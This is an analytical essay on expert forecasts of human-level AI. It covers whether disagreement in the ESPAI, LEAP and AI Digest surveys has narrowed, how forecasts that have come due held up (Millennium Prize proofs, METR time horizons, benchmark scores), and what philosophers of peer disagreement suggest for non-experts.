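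Forecasters who extrapolated from recent trends have been more accurate lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress more than AI experts did. But this kind of evidence changes people's views slowly if they disagree about what it shows.

The 2023 participants were also unusual because the institute had picked them for their strong disagreement. Most ESPAI respondents have thought far less about the future of AI, so a few weeks of discussion might change those respondents' forecasts more. Social ties may also matter, since one of the most informative things for both sides to learn was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to be treating a trusted colleague's change of mind as evidence than trying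 to fit in.

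## Whether the spread has narrowed since 2016

AI researchers gave earlier dates for human-level AI in 2023 than in 2016. They may still disagree as much as before, because their dates could all have moved earlier without getting closer together.

### How the centre has moved

In the averaged ESPAI forecasts, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Nearly all the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. For FAOL, the dates were 2138, 2164 and 2116.

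The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is too small to interpret. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave the date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later got 2060 from the same answers after small changes to the code and data cleaning. AI Impacts also described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years are the time that passed between the surveys.

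The evidence for a change in 2023 is much stronger. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers in the fixed-probabilities format, leaving out the most extreme ones. The wait for an even chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 17 years. For FAOL the interval was 13 to 62 years, so the wait clearly shortened, but by an uncertain amount. Even the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

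By contrast, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

Consider three researchers who expect an even chance of HLMI in 7, 20 and 50 years, the 15th-percentile, median and 85th-percentile answers from 2023. Suppose that a breakthrough persuades all three to halve their answers, to 3.5, 10 and 25 years. To find their probabilities for particular years, we can give each of them a curve of the same shape as the invented respondent's from earlier, stretched or compressed to fit their own median. This is how far apart the earliest and latest of the three are before and after the breakthrough:

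| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in years | 43 | 21.5 |
| Ratio of the longest wait to the shortest | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Probabilities of HLMI within 5 years | 3% and 36% | 8% and 66% |
| Probabilities of HLMI within 40 years | 41% and 100% | 71% and 100% |

The gap in years between the forecasts halves, but their ratio stays the same. The gap between the probabilities researchers give for HLMI within five years grows from 33 percentage points to nearly 60, because the researcher with the earliest forecast now thinks HLMI will probably exist by then, while the one with the latest still doubts it. The gap for HLMI within 40 years falls from nearly 60 points to about 30.

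Each measure can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. The gap in years shrinks if everyone shortens their expected wait by the same proportion. The ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one grows as time passes, even if nobody changes their date. People's probabilities for a fixed year must eventually converge, since by December 2046 almost everyone will agree on whether HLMI will exist by 2047.

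The ratio is probably the best guide to whether researchers still disagree about the pace of progress. For someone planning for 2035, the probabilities researchers give for 2035 matter more, and by that measure they could be further apart than ever even if their predicted dates were closer together.

### What the published figures show

The most direct test would compare the same percentiles of the individual answers from each round. Adamczewski gives these percentiles only for 2023. For 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts published charts of the individual curves without percentiles, but anyone could calculate the 2022 percentiles from the anonymised answers it released.

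A rough substitute is the distance between the 10% and 50% dates on the averaged curves, which Grace and colleagues give for all three rounds:

| Milestone and round | 10% likely | 50% likely | Gap in years | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 36 | 5.0 |
| HLMI, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 5.4 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 20 | 6.0 |
| FAOL, 2016 | 2036 | 2138 | 102 | 6.1 |
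| FAOL, 2022 | 2050 | 2164 | 114 | 5.1 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 2037 | 2116 | 79 | 6.6 |

The spread in the HLMI forecast narrowed by almost half in years but widened slightly as a ratio. That increase is too small to rely on because the dates are given in whole years. If the wait for a 10% chance in the 2023 forecast was between 3.5 and 4.5 years, the ratio could be anywhere from 5.3 to 6.9. Still, the ratios show no sign of narrowing for either milestone.

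These figures cover only the lower half of each curve, and they combine disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. The ratio could stay the same if researchers came to agree more while each became less sure of their own forecast.

The confidence band around the averaged curve narrowed in 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". They published the spread of answers to the survey's questions about human extinction in both rounds, so those answers can be compared directly. One question asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 149 people answered it in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023. The interquartile range was 19 percentage points wide both times, and the standard deviation went from 22 points to 23. The spread also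 hardly changed for a version of the question about losing control of AI.

These answers concern risk rather than dates. But between the same two rounds, the date when researchers expected HLMI moved 13 years, while how much they disagreed about its dangers barely changed.

Other answers do show some narrowing. In 2016 and 2022, the organisers asked how likely it was that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. The argument is that AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The share choosing one of the two most extreme answers, "quite unlikely" or "quite likely", fell from 37% of 232 respondents in 2016 to 27% of 386 in 2022, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The HLMI date barely moved over those six years, so opinions can move closer together while the central forecast stays about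 the same.

Researchers who studied in different regions also seem to have moved closer on dates. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in North America expected to wait about 2.5 times as long for HLMI as those who had studied in Asia. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the North American group expected to wait about twice as long. In 2023, the group from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Since the overall expected wait was 24 years, this implies waits of roughly 17 and 28 years, a ratio of about 1.6. This comparison is imperfect because the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions, which may hide a larger gap with North America. A narrower gap between regions would also have little effect on the total spread, because region explains only a small part of it.

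### Different people in each round

Even with exact percentiles for every round, it would be hard to tell whether individual researchers had changed their minds. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later, after the 2016 survey. AI research had also grown and changed, and newcomers who joined after the success of large language models may have predicted earlier dates.

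The move from two publication venues to six is less of a problem, because it hardly changed the HLMI date and shifted the FAOL date by only about six years. But AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023. That could matter for FAOL, because thinking about particular jobs first seems to affect the answers.

The small samples in earlier rounds also add noise. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016. If their probabilities had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 7 points either side. The 2023 FAOL curve rises by only about half a point a year between 20% and 50%, so an error of 7 points could move the 50% date by 14 years or more. Chance could therefore account for much of the difference between the 50% dates of 2138 and 2116.

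The 2019 survey used a different definition, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to meet than HLMI, which covers every task. The 289 people who answered gave a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when Zhang and colleagues analysed both groups in the same way. If the easier definition led people to give earlier dates, the similar results could hide a real move towards later dates.

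Zhang and colleagues also changed how the individual gamma curves were combined. They took the median of each of the two parameters across respondents, instead of averaging everyone's probabilities. This produces a steeper curve from the same answers, so a reader comparing their chart with one from ESPAI could easily mistake the change of method for growing agreement.

### Asking the same people again

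A panel survey avoids most of these problems because the same people answer each time. It can also show whether researchers who predicted early dates and those who predicted late ones have moved closer together.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small panel of this kind. They contacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016, heard back from 84, and could match 49 to their earlier answers. These 49 people saw the original HLMI definition. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so after three years they expected to wait about 11 years longer than before. The change is not statistically significant in a group this small. The group was also not fully representative, since 14% of those who responded had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't respond. Still, the panel's date moved 14 years while the separate samples differed by two, so comparing separate samples might miss a large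 change in the same people's forecasts.

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and repeated questions they had already answered, to compare the same people's answers over time. Its page of 2022 results does not include findings from this panel.

Panels have a trap of their own. Suppose each person's answer, measured as a logarithm, is the sum of a settled view and a passing mood. Let $S$ be the variance of the settled views and $N$ the variance of the moods. If someone's first answer is a distance $x_1$ from the group's average, we should expect their next answer, $x_2$, to be closer:

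$$E[x_2 \mid x_1] = \frac{S}{S+N}\,x_1$$

If $S$ and $N$ are equal, people with extreme first answers will on average move halfway to the centre, even if nobody's settled view has changed. Others will move outwards, so the total variance stays at $S + N$. The spread in a panel has therefore really narrowed only if the variance of the whole group falls.

The best matched results so far come from LEAP, though they concern AI's impact rather than its timing. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

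The Forecasting Research Institute compared the first and second forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Across both groups, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Most of these larger changes cancelled out in the average.

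The 74% figure makes opinions seem more stable than they may be. One level on this scale is the gap between electricity and agriculture, which is five times the experts' average change. Someone could therefore raise their forecast substantially and still count as staying within one level.

The gap between the experts' average and the superforecasters' fell by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17. But the gap between the experts and the public, whose average rose by only 0.07, widened from 0.68 to 0.81. The experts may also agree more with one another than before, because the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. This is only a partial measure, since the other 47% could have moved further apart. A full answer would require the spread of all the experts' forecasts in both waves.

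### LEAP's dates for AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave (April and May 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts typically expect it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the spread between experts, which the institute's highlights from this wave do not give. On LEAP's earlier questions, disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variance. If the same were true here, the experts' central dates would be spread about as widely as a typical expert's own range, and the middle half of those dates might run from the late 2030s to the mid-2060s. This is only a guess, because disagreement's share of the variance differs a lot from question to question.

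The dates also leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date. These figures combine medians from separate questions, so they only approximate any real expert's view.

The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was 14 years later than the experts', although the milestone and many of the participants were different.

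Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on a narrower milestone too. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, however, all three groups gave median forecasts of three to three and a half hours for the length of task a model could complete at that success rate. They agreed closely about the next eight months but diverged after that, as people do when they start from the same facts but expect different rates of progress.

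The LEAP panel can't yet show whether AGI dates are converging, because its first matched comparison of any question, in the spring 2026 wave, did not include them. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, focused on catastrophic risk, and the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) give no new AGI dates.

### Differences between groups of forecasters

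Groups of forecasters also give widely different dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares five groups, including users of the forecasting site Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters that has studied AI closely. These are the years by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by |
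|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |

Part of this 21-year gap arises because people knew more in 2025 than in 2022. The superforecasters gave their dates before ChatGPT came out, and Samotsvety's forecast moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. The definitions also differ. The researchers forecast HLMI, the three groups of forecasters used a version of AGI that includes some robotics, and it is unclear what the company leaders meant by the term.

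Forecasts made a few months apart can differ almost as much. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In April and May, the typical LEAP expert gave about a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The definitions probably don't explain this gap, because each is stricter in some respects. Metaculus requires general robotic abilities, which LEAP does not, but it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. Who takes part may explain the gap better, since 80,000 Hours notes that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI.

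Individual forecasters can be just as far apart. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, which gave "superhuman coders", a narrower milestone than AGI, roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. Even for AGI, his median was at one point around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away.

Forecast dates have not moved steadily earlier. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away as recently as 2020. It then moved much closer, but over the year to February 2026 the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both moved later by two years.

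These comparisons show that some experts now expect very early dates, but they don't show how many. Finding that out would require another broad survey. The 2024 round of ESPAI could help, but AI Impacts still listed its results as forthcoming in October 2025.

### A poll from the early 1970s

Wide disagreement is much older than ESPAI. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He had asked them how many years it would take to achieve "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom give the results as 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50.

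These figures add up to only 62%. They may be counts of people, not percentages, since 62 answers from a group of 67 is more plausible than a poll with over a third of its results missing. If so, 29% of those who answered expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 40% thought it would take more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, compared with 20 for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format in 2023. The poll cannot show whether the spread was wider then, because the "more than 50" category has no upper limit.

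Opinion has converged before, on very late dates. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 81% of those who voted chose one of the two latest options, "more than 50 years" or "never". Far fewer people chose an early date than in Michie's poll, though the Dartmouth question was more demanding. Within two decades, the heads of leading AI companies were giving dates only a few years away.

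## What the forecasts that have come due show about accuracy

Most of these answers must be far off, whatever happens, because they differ so much. In 2023, the middle 70% of ESPAI respondents who named a year for an even chance of HLMI gave waits of 7 to 50 years. If the logarithms of all the waits follow a bell curve, as in the earlier calculations, at most about a third of the answers can be within a factor of 1.5 of the actual wait.

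Someone who gives 20 years as a central estimate may not be surprised if HLMI takes 40. But about one respondent in seven was nearly certain that HLMI would exist by 2040, and about as many were nearly certain that it would not, so one of these groups will be badly wrong.

### Why the average can still be close

The average of many poor forecasts can be a good one, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If $n$ people give forecasts $x_i$ with average $\bar x$, and the true value is $T$, then

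$$(\bar x - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The proof follows the same steps as the earlier proof of the variance formula.

Ana, Ben and Carla expect HLMI in 10, 20 and 60 years, so their average is 30. Suppose it actually takes 15 years. Their errors are 5, 5 and 45 years, and the squares of these average 692. The variance of their answers is 467. The average is 15 years off, and its squared error is 225, which is 692 − 467. Other true values give these results:

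| True wait | Mean squared individual error | Variance of the answers | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 692 | 467 | 225 |
| 30 years | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| 100 years | 5,367 | 467 | 4,900 |

By this measure, the average always does at least as well as a randomly chosen member of the group can be expected to do, because a variance is never negative. But it doesn't have to do better than most of them. If the true wait is 15 years, Ana and Ben are each off by 5 years, while the average is off by 15 because Carla's forecast pulls it up.

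The last row of the table is the worrying one because if HLMI takes 100 years, all three people's forecasts are too early, and averaging them barely helps. Disagreement reduces the error of an average only to the extent that people err in different directions.

More respondents don't solve this problem. Suppose everyone shares a bias of $b$ years, and each person also has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the average is then

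$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If forecasters share a bias of 10 years and have individual errors of 25 years, the typical error is 27 years for one person's forecast, 18 for the average of three, and 10 for the average of 1,714. Adding more respondents would not reduce the error below 10 years. Some shared bias is likely because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems. The amount they disagree doesn't show how large that bias is, since moving everyone's date ten years later would leave the spread unchanged. The only way to detect a shared bias is to compare forecasts with what happened.

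### Famous problems in mathematics

The clearest miss so far is a forecast about mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". About 250 people gave estimates, and the averaged forecast reached 50% in 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

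AI solved one of these problems less than three years later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents showed that solutions can "blow up", and that a computer checked the proof in the programming language Lean.

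On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

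The Riemann proof does not strictly fit the ESPAI question, because a human contributed to it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes result fits much better. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute as subject experts.

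The averaged forecast was far too late, even if a strict reader counts coordination as human input. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year, and it is hard to believe that doing without the coordinators would take until 2050.

The averaged forecast still allowed for early success. If its curve had the same shape as the earlier invented respondent's, stretched to a median of 27 years, it would have put the chance of success within three years at about 3%. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, since the average includes some people who expected success soon.

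LEAP's experts made their forecasts two years later, in 2025, and had an easier milestone to consider: whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP scores forecasts by squared error, where 0 is perfect and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are the median expert's answers, with the score for each if the outcome is "yes":

| By the end of | Median expert | Squared error |
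|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more. Answers of 30% and 81% would score 0.49 and 0.04, so the experts who expected the fastest progress were closest to the outcome.

To officially count the 2027 question as a "yes", Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially, found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If the institute makes no such report in time, the answer is "no".

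The Clay Mathematics Institute won't award a prize by then, because a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then stand for at least two years and win broad acceptance (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*). But LEAP's question requires only a report. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", while stressing that mathematicians still have to understand the proof.

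That probably means the question will resolve "yes" for 2027. If the Forecasting Research Institute decides the statement isn't enough, the median expert's forecast of 10% will get an excellent score of 0.01, even though AI did what the question was meant to cover.

### Scores and time horizons

LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, also look too low. Panelists forecast the highest score on the three easiest of its four tiers by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. They answered in 2025, when the best score they were shown was 19%, from April. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, the median member of the public expected 50%, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%.

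By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. It had risen nearly two fifths of the way from 19% to 75% in about eight months, with five years left. The question is about the highest score so far, so the answer cannot fall.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which AI agents succeed 80% of the time, come due at the end of 2026. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

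On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute staff noted that this was within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians. It exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left before the forecasts came due.

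Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the recent trend as a doubling every 129 days. At that rate, 3.1 hours in May would become about 11 hours by the end of December, and 1.5 hours in April would become about 6 hours. By either calculation, the forecasts were much too low. But Metavert also notes that, as of October, METR had published no 80% figure for newer leading models. If METR publishes none before the question closes, the official answer could stay near 3.1 hours, and the forecasts would look accurate because newer models were missing from the data.

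*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make METR's time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds, from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

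Some forecasts of fast progress have failed on the same measure. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was perhaps 1.5 times as fast as the historical rate, with no very large jump. Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record in January 2026, had a 50% horizon of about five hours.

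### A survey with a fixed closing date

The AI Digest's 2025 survey offers a fairer comparison, because participants made all their forecasts for the end of the same year. These are the median forecasts for the questions with numerical answers, from Epoch AI's analysis:

| Question | Value participants saw | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
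| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

No part of the range of forecasts was consistently the most accurate. The middle forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Higher forecasts were closer on Cybench and revenue, while lower forecasts were closer on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern.

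Epoch AI compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the late group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. Expecting HLMI early therefore made little difference to how well people forecast the next year.

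Nearly all the participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey mostly compared people who expected it early with people who expected it very early. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of people who expect HLMI in 2080. Participants also answered at different times, which affected their accuracy. Soon after FrontierMath came out, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high.

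The large error on revenue is harder to explain. The $4.7 billion in the question relied on an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected of well-judged ranges. For revenue, only 58% did, so people who judge their uncertainty well on one kind of question can be overconfident on another.

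There is less evidence on whether the same people are right across questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the group expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the group expected. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-Bench Verified, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

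Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, soon doubted her next forecast. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. By March, after METR estimated 12 hours for a new Claude model, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show that her forecast was wrong. These are only four people, and a real test would check whether everyone's scores on some questions predict their scores on others.

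### Why early results favour fast forecasts

Forecasters who expected rapid progress did best on the Millennium Prize question but had no advantage in the AI Digest survey. Part of the reason may be when the questions come due. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled as "yes" in 2026, but not as "no" until 2040, so all such questions settled before their deadline have gone the way those forecasters expected.

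To see how misleading this can be, take ten milestones, of which two happen by a given date. A cautious forecaster gives each a 20% chance, and a bold one gives each 60%:

| Squared error | Cautious (20%) | Bold (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two milestones that happened | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| All ten milestones | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The cautious forecaster was exactly right about how often such things happen, but the bold one would seem much better to anyone who looked only at the two successes. The AI Digest survey avoids this error because it scored every numerical question at the end of 2025, whatever had happened by then.

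For the same reason, one solved problem doesn't refute a forecast of 20%. Someone who gives 20% to many unrelated events should see one in five of them happen. The LEAP panel's forecasts don't count as hundreds of separate failures, because all the experts were forecasting the same event. The Riemann proof adds less evidence than a second independent test would, because it came only ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes result and probably resulted largely from the same advances in AI.

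Still, the result is evidence about whose view of AI is more accurate. If one expert gave the event a 60% chance and another 20%, it was three times as likely on the first expert's view as on the second's. The forecasts for mathematics, revenue and probably time horizons also missed in the same direction, as they would if forecasters shared a bias towards expecting slow progress. These misses overlap too much to show how large that bias is.

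### From mathematics to all human work

A forecaster can be badly wrong about mathematics and still be right about HLMI, because an error about the order in which AI will master tasks is weak evidence about when it will master the last one. In the 2023 ESPAI, the averaged forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 and for solving a famous mathematical problem in 2050, even though machines that can do every task can also solve such problems. Respondents apparently considered these problems among the hardest tasks for AI. AI has now solved two of them while people still outperform it at other tasks, so respondents were wrong about which tasks are hard as well as about the pace of progress.

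Some evidence also supports the sceptics' doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to work that is hard to check. In November 2026, METR tested models on harder and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

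The gap also appears in ordinary company work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because they compare different sets of tasks and rely on converting one benchmark measure to another. Even so, a gap this large supports the view that scores would rise quickly but be a poor guide to HLMI. The revenue figures are evidence against that view, because customers' spending on AI grew far faster than even a group with early HLMI dates had predicted.

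Few forecasts of human-level AI have come due, and the old ones predicted it too early. In Donald Michie's 1973 poll, about 60% of those who answered seem to have expected human-level AI within 50 years, and few people would say that it existed by 2023. The averaged 2016 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive by then, an outcome to which the forecast had given a 90% chance.

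## What a non-expert should conclude when experts disagree

Few long-range forecasts have been settled, so a non-expert can't simply follow whoever has been right before. Philosophers have studied how people of equal ability should respond when they reach different answers, and how an outsider should choose between experts whose reasoning they can't check. Most readers of AI surveys are outsiders, but the debate about equals also matters to them because it addresses how much another person's opinion is worth as evidence.

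### Two diners and a bill

The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is confident everyone owes $43, and the other is just as confident it is $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

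In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga calls this the equal weight view. Before the bill came, each diner would have given themselves a 50% chance of being right if the two disagreed. Elga argues that this figure should stay at 50% once they do disagree, unless there is a reason to change it that doesn't depend on the disputed sum, such as noticing that the other diner is half asleep. Views like Elga's and Christensen's, which hold that a person should move towards the opinion of an equal who disagrees, are called conciliatory.

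Elga's main argument is about what happens if people refuse to do this. If you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right whenever you and your friend disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would conclude, without checking a single answer, that you had been right in about 70 of them and were clearly better at arithmetic. Your friend could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

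If the friend calculates a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the other diner can dismiss it, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports giving a hypothesis 20%, and of two people who study it, one says 20% and the other says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the evidence counts as well as the two opinions, so the person who said 80% should move further. He also thinks the view makes it too easy for a belief to count as reasonable. If the evidence supports 30%, but two people misjudge it and say 70% and 90%, they can meet at 80% and consider themselves justified.

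Kelly thinks even good reasoners should take other people's views into account. A mathematician with a correct proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another rejects it. Christensen thinks good reasoners should adjust their views more than Kelly recommends, because they usually can't tell that they are the ones who reasoned well. He imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She should ask someone to check the dose, even if she is one of the 1% who still get it right.

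Another problem for the conciliatory view is that capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who gave their opinions equal weight would have to become less conciliatory. Elga responds in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010) that people should give ground on many subjects, but not on how to treat disagreement itself.

This dispute hardly matters to someone who knows only the experts' opinions. Kelly accepts that if all you know is that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%, then 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer. He disagrees with Elga and Christensen about people who also have the evidence.

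### From restaurant bills to forecasts

Christensen gives another example, closer to AI timelines, in which two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and one gives a 55% chance of rain while the other gives 45%. He thinks each should move their estimate towards the other's.

But the meteorologists know they are equals because many of their past forecasts have been scored. Nobody has such a record for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so AI researchers can judge one another only by general ability or by their views on related questions.

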